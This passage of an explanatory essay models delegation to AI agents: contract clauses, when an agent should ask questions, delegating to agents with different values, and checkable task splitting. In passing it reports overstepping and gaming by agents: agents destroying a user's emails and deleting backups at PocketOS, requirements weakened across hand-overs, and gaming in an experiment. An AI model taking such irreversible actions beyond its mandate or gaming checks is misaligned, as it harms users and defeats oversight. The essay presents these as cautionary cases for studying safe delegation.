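| 40 | **32** | 28 | 0 |

A rigid clause is best when s is between c/p and c/(1 − p), which is 5 to 20 here. Below that range no clause is worth writing, and above it a full clause is best. Battigalli and Maggi (2008) state the same ordering as a general result in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*.

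Uncertainty makes rigid clauses less attractive. If only 60% of bags are red, the range shrinks to between 6.7 and 10, and at 50% it disappears. Some tasks that had a rigid clause now justify a contingent one, and others no longer justify any clause.

A principal can write less for an agent that usually does the right thing without instructions. If it does so 90% of the time, a rigid clause that is right 80% of the time makes the outcome worse, and a contingent clause is worth its cost of 8 only if s exceeds 80.

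But the model also limits the principal's loss from an unregulated task to the value of doing that task properly. An AI agent can do far more damage than the task was worth. Yue's lost emails, for example, mattered much more than a tidy inbox. Even a minor task may therefore justify a careful clause if the agent could destroy something valuable while doing it.

#### Instructions that a principal reuses

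If a task recurs, the principal can write a simple instruction and amend it whenever circumstances change, or write a contingent instruction that covers the changes in advance. Suppose that describing an event or an action takes 4 units of effort, an amendment takes 2, circumstances switch with a probability of 20% each period, and the principal gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before. The simple instruction and its amendments then take 7.6 units on average, slightly less than the 8 for a contingent instruction, which describes both an event and an action. If the probability of a switch is 40%, they take 11.2, more than the contingent instruction. A longer relationship also favours the contingent instruction, because the principal writes it only once.

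A third approach is to start with the simple instruction and add the condition the first time it matters. This can take the least effort when the initial circumstances tend to last longer than the alternative. Battigalli and Maggi cite a study of natural gas supply contracts in the United States, many of which gained conditions over time. A software team does much the same when it adds a line to its AI agent's standing instructions after each surprise.

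Clauses also cost something to enforce. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry's *Contractibility Design* (2025) distinguishes front-end costs, such as drafting, from back-end costs, such as producing evidence of a breach. According to AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, they find that even tiny front-end costs can make an incomplete contract the best choice when the stakes are high. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, by contrast, the best contract covers every task if writing costs are low enough.

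### When the agent should ask

An agent that notices a gap in the specification should ask about it when the expected loss that an answer would avoid is greater than the loss from asking, including the delay and the interruption.

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and following the wrong one loses 50 units of value. An agent that follows the more likely reading expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. If asking a question loses 3 units and the answer identifies the right reading, asking saves 7 units on average. If the principal might not know the answer, asking is still worthwhile as long as the chance of a useful reply is above 30%.

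The calculation depends heavily on whether anyone can undo a mistake:

| If the agent follows the wrong reading | Chance that it is wrong | Expected loss without asking | Effect of a question costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the loss of 50 is permanent | 20% | 10 | saves 7 |
| the principal always notices and repairs it for 5 | 20% | 1 | wastes 2 |
| the principal notices half the time | 20% | 5.5 | saves 2.5 |
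| the loss is permanent and costs 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | saves 2 |

In the last row, the agent is 99.9% sure and should still ask. The third row shows that being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake. With these figures, the agent can skip the question only if the principal notices mistakes at least 78% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction, and want stricter controls on deleting a database or sending an external email than on flagging a database entry or drafting an email. An agent can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. Yue's agent could have moved the emails to a holding folder for her to review. Most questions about individual emails would then have been unnecessary.

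An agent can do better by following the less likely reading of an instruction if a mistake would then do less harm. Suppose one reading is 80% likely to be right. Following it when it is wrong loses 50, but following the other when it is wrong loses only 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for the more likely reading and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the less likely one. Asking a question would save only 1 more.

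Questions are also more valuable when the answer applies to later work. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of misreading an order, a misreading would lose 5 units of value, and asking a question would lose 3. For a single order, the expected loss from not asking is 1, so the question isn't worthwhile. If the same misreading would affect ten orders, the expected loss is 10, and the agent should ask before the first one.

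This requires the agent to judge its own uncertainty well. In the original example, an agent that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time expects to lose only 0.5, so it never asks and loses 10 on average. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

### Delegating to an agent with different values

A question doesn't help if the agent understands what the principal wants but prefers something else. People still use such agents, including financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Herrmann models the choice between delegating and deciding alone using three properties of the agent: its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how close its values are to the principal's) and its reach (which options and problems it can access).

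Letting an agent make every decision is very hard to justify. Even if the principal and agent share the same values, the principal must trust the agent totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she must expect the same. If their values may differ, the agent must also prefer one option to another whenever the principal would do so after learning what the agent believes and wants. If the range of possible decisions is rich enough, a single disagreement means that there is some decision she should keep.

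Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of Herrmann's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it when deciding alone. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box. But opening it also gives him a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3, with equal probability.

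| Possible contents | Alice decides | Bob decides, with no private stake | Bob decides, with his private stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3 or 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −50, 30 or 80 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

(The figures are Alice's average payoffs.)

With the small box, Bob's information adds 0.33 and his private stake takes away 0.42, so Alice should decide for herself. If the contents are multiplied by ten, she should let Bob decide, because his stake is then too small to change any of his choices. His values are still just as far from hers. Larger contents would not justify delegating if his stake grew with them, as a percentage commission does.

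Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has access to better options, even if it has no better information. In another of Herrmann's examples, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but she can choose only among three kinds of box, while he can also get two better kinds. If every kind available to each of them is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.90, so she gains by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23 per box.

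Giving an agent more options is dangerous when its values differ from the principal's. If a new box always contains −3, an agent with Alice's values leaves it closed, but Bob opens it whenever he has a bonus of 4 for doing so. The chemical reaction in Garrett's example is an extreme case of an option the principal would have been better off without.

To apply the framework, the principal needs to know which problems she would face alone, which ones the agent would face, and how often the agent would choose badly. Herrmann suggests learning this by delegating some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations, this approach settled on the better choice. It suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, but a principal cannot learn by trial and error whether to delegate a decision that comes up only once.

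### When the user cannot tell cases apart

Alice could see which size of box she had, but often a user cannot tell which cases an agent handles well. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design an agent for such a user. The user sees some features of a case and the agent sees others. She either decides the case herself or hands it over without reviewing the result, depending on whether she or the agent does better on average in cases that look the same to her.

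Suppose the agent buys things online and has to set the highest price worth paying. The buyer knows which of four needs she has, and the agent knows which of four states the market is in. All 16 combinations are equally likely. The numbers come from an example by Greenwood and colleagues:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right price, need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
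| Right price, need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Right price, need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Right price, need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Price set by a general-purpose agent | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Price set by the best delegate | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the price error. A buyer with no agent loses 204 on average. With the general-purpose agent, which uses the average of each column, the buyer delegates needs 1, 2 and 4 but keeps need 3, for which she already knows the right price, and her average loss falls to 54.5. The best delegate ignores need 3 and averages only the other three rows, which reduces the loss to 5.3.

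Testing each agent on its own would lead to choosing the wrong design. The best delegate's average loss over all 16 combinations is 268, higher than the general-purpose agent's 202, because the delegate does badly on need 3, which no sensible buyer would give it. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large once people decide when to use them.

The designer chooses which of the user's categories the agent should handle. Each category left to the user adds a loss because she has to treat all its cases alike, and each category given to the agent can make its columns more varied. Four categories give only 16 choices to compare, but ten yes-or-no features that the user can see give 1,024 categories and 2^1024 choices.

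Finding the best delegate is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method solves every instance of the problem unless P equals NP. This holds even if the designer knows everything about the problem except which case will come up. Efficient methods do exist when either the user or the agent sees only a few features, and when the user's features are independent of the agent's and the right action is a weighted sum of all the features.

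Designers can also release an agent, see where people use it, redesign it for those cases and repeat. In the shopping example, one round turns the general-purpose agent into the best delegate. In general, the process can stop at a design that is better only than similar designs, although it often did quite well in simulations. It also depends on users learning where the agent is reliable, since the model assumes they know this for every category they can recognise.

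The remaining loss of 5.3 arises because the agent doesn't know which need the buyer has. If it could ask, it would set the right price every time. But the buyer can't always explain everything she knows, and for a cheap purchase, asking might be more trouble than the error.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the principal keeps splitting the task until each part fits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The principal compares several ways of splitting the task, gets estimates of cost and success for each, and keeps the unused ones as backups. The specification sets out roles, resource limits, how often the agent must report, and what proof of ability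 it needs.

The proposal describes a framework without testing it, so the evidence has to come from other work. Doubly-efficient debate gives theoretical support because it lets a judge check one small step instead of a whole argument, but it applies only to tasks that the parties can write out as steps.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives limited evidence on a related idea, matching resources to the task. In 240 runs on 60 tasks with checkable results, encouraging wording in the prompt had no detectable effect. Giving the agent more computation and other resources where needed raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Spending that much more increases successes per pound only if the agent would otherwise succeed less than 21% of the time, because success cannot exceed 100%. There was less gaming in a simulation that also varied checking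 and future rewards, but neither experiment tested splitting tasks.

Splitting a task adds work. Suppose an agent fails at a task 20% of the time and nobody can check the whole result. Splitting the task into ten parts and checking each one would catch every failure in time to fix it, but specifying and checking the parts would take 3 units of effort each, or 30 in total.

| Value of the task | Delegated whole | Delegated in ten checked parts |
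|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 970 |

For the smaller task, accepting the failures loses less than trying to prevent them. A principal that could do the task alone with effort worth less than 20 should keep it.

The calculation also assumes that the parts together achieve what the principal wanted. If the manufacturer split its search into finding prices, confirming delivery dates and picking the lowest price, every part could pass its check and the firm would still end up with supplier B. Each hand-over between parts is also another point where a requirement can be weakened, as happened in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

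Some tasks remain hard to check however finely the principal splits them. Software can check a logo's size and file format, but not whether the logo is compelling. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks need a person to supply the values and give repeated feedback. For such tasks, the rule is more useful as a way to find the parts that need a person than as a condition for delegating.

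### Misunderstandings nobody has thought of

An agent can compare two readings it has thought of, but the right one may be a third that neither it nor the principal has thought of. Neither can then put a probability on that misunderstanding, so the agent can't rely on the rule for asking to detect it. The same objection applies to the other models because they assume that Battigalli and Maggi's parties can list every relevant event, that Herrmann's principal has a probability for every state of the world, and that Greenwood and colleagues' designer knows the right action in every case.

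People can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models parties who know that their contract may turn out to be unsuitable, but not how, and who can put more effort into thinking before they sign. A principal can use its own records to decide whether further thought is worthwhile. If one job in 50 goes wrong in a way that nobody foresaw, at an average cost of 400, the expected loss is 8 per job. A review that costs 3 per job and catches half of these problems saves 4 on average, so it is worth doing even though nobody can say what it will find.

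This works for surprises that are frequent enough to count. A hundred jobs without a failure are weak evidence about rare disasters, because a failure rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. If a failure would cause a loss of 5,000, a 3% rate means an expected loss of 150 per job.

A principal that can only give a range of probabilities can use the highest one. If the chance of a misreading is between 1% and 20% and the loss from it is 50, the expected loss is between 0.5 and 10. A cautious agent compares the 10 with the loss from asking a question, and asks if that loss is 3. Some of these questions will turn out to be unnecessary, and using the top of the range doesn't help with a possibility that the range leaves out.

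The most robust response is to limit the damage instead of predicting the cause. If spending limits, narrow permissions and backups cap the loss from any job at 10, even a misunderstanding that nobody imagined cannot cause a loss of more than 10, however likely it is. To set this cap, the principal needs to know what the agent can do, but not every way it might misread the task. Backups don't cap the loss if the agent can delete them, as it could at PocketOS.
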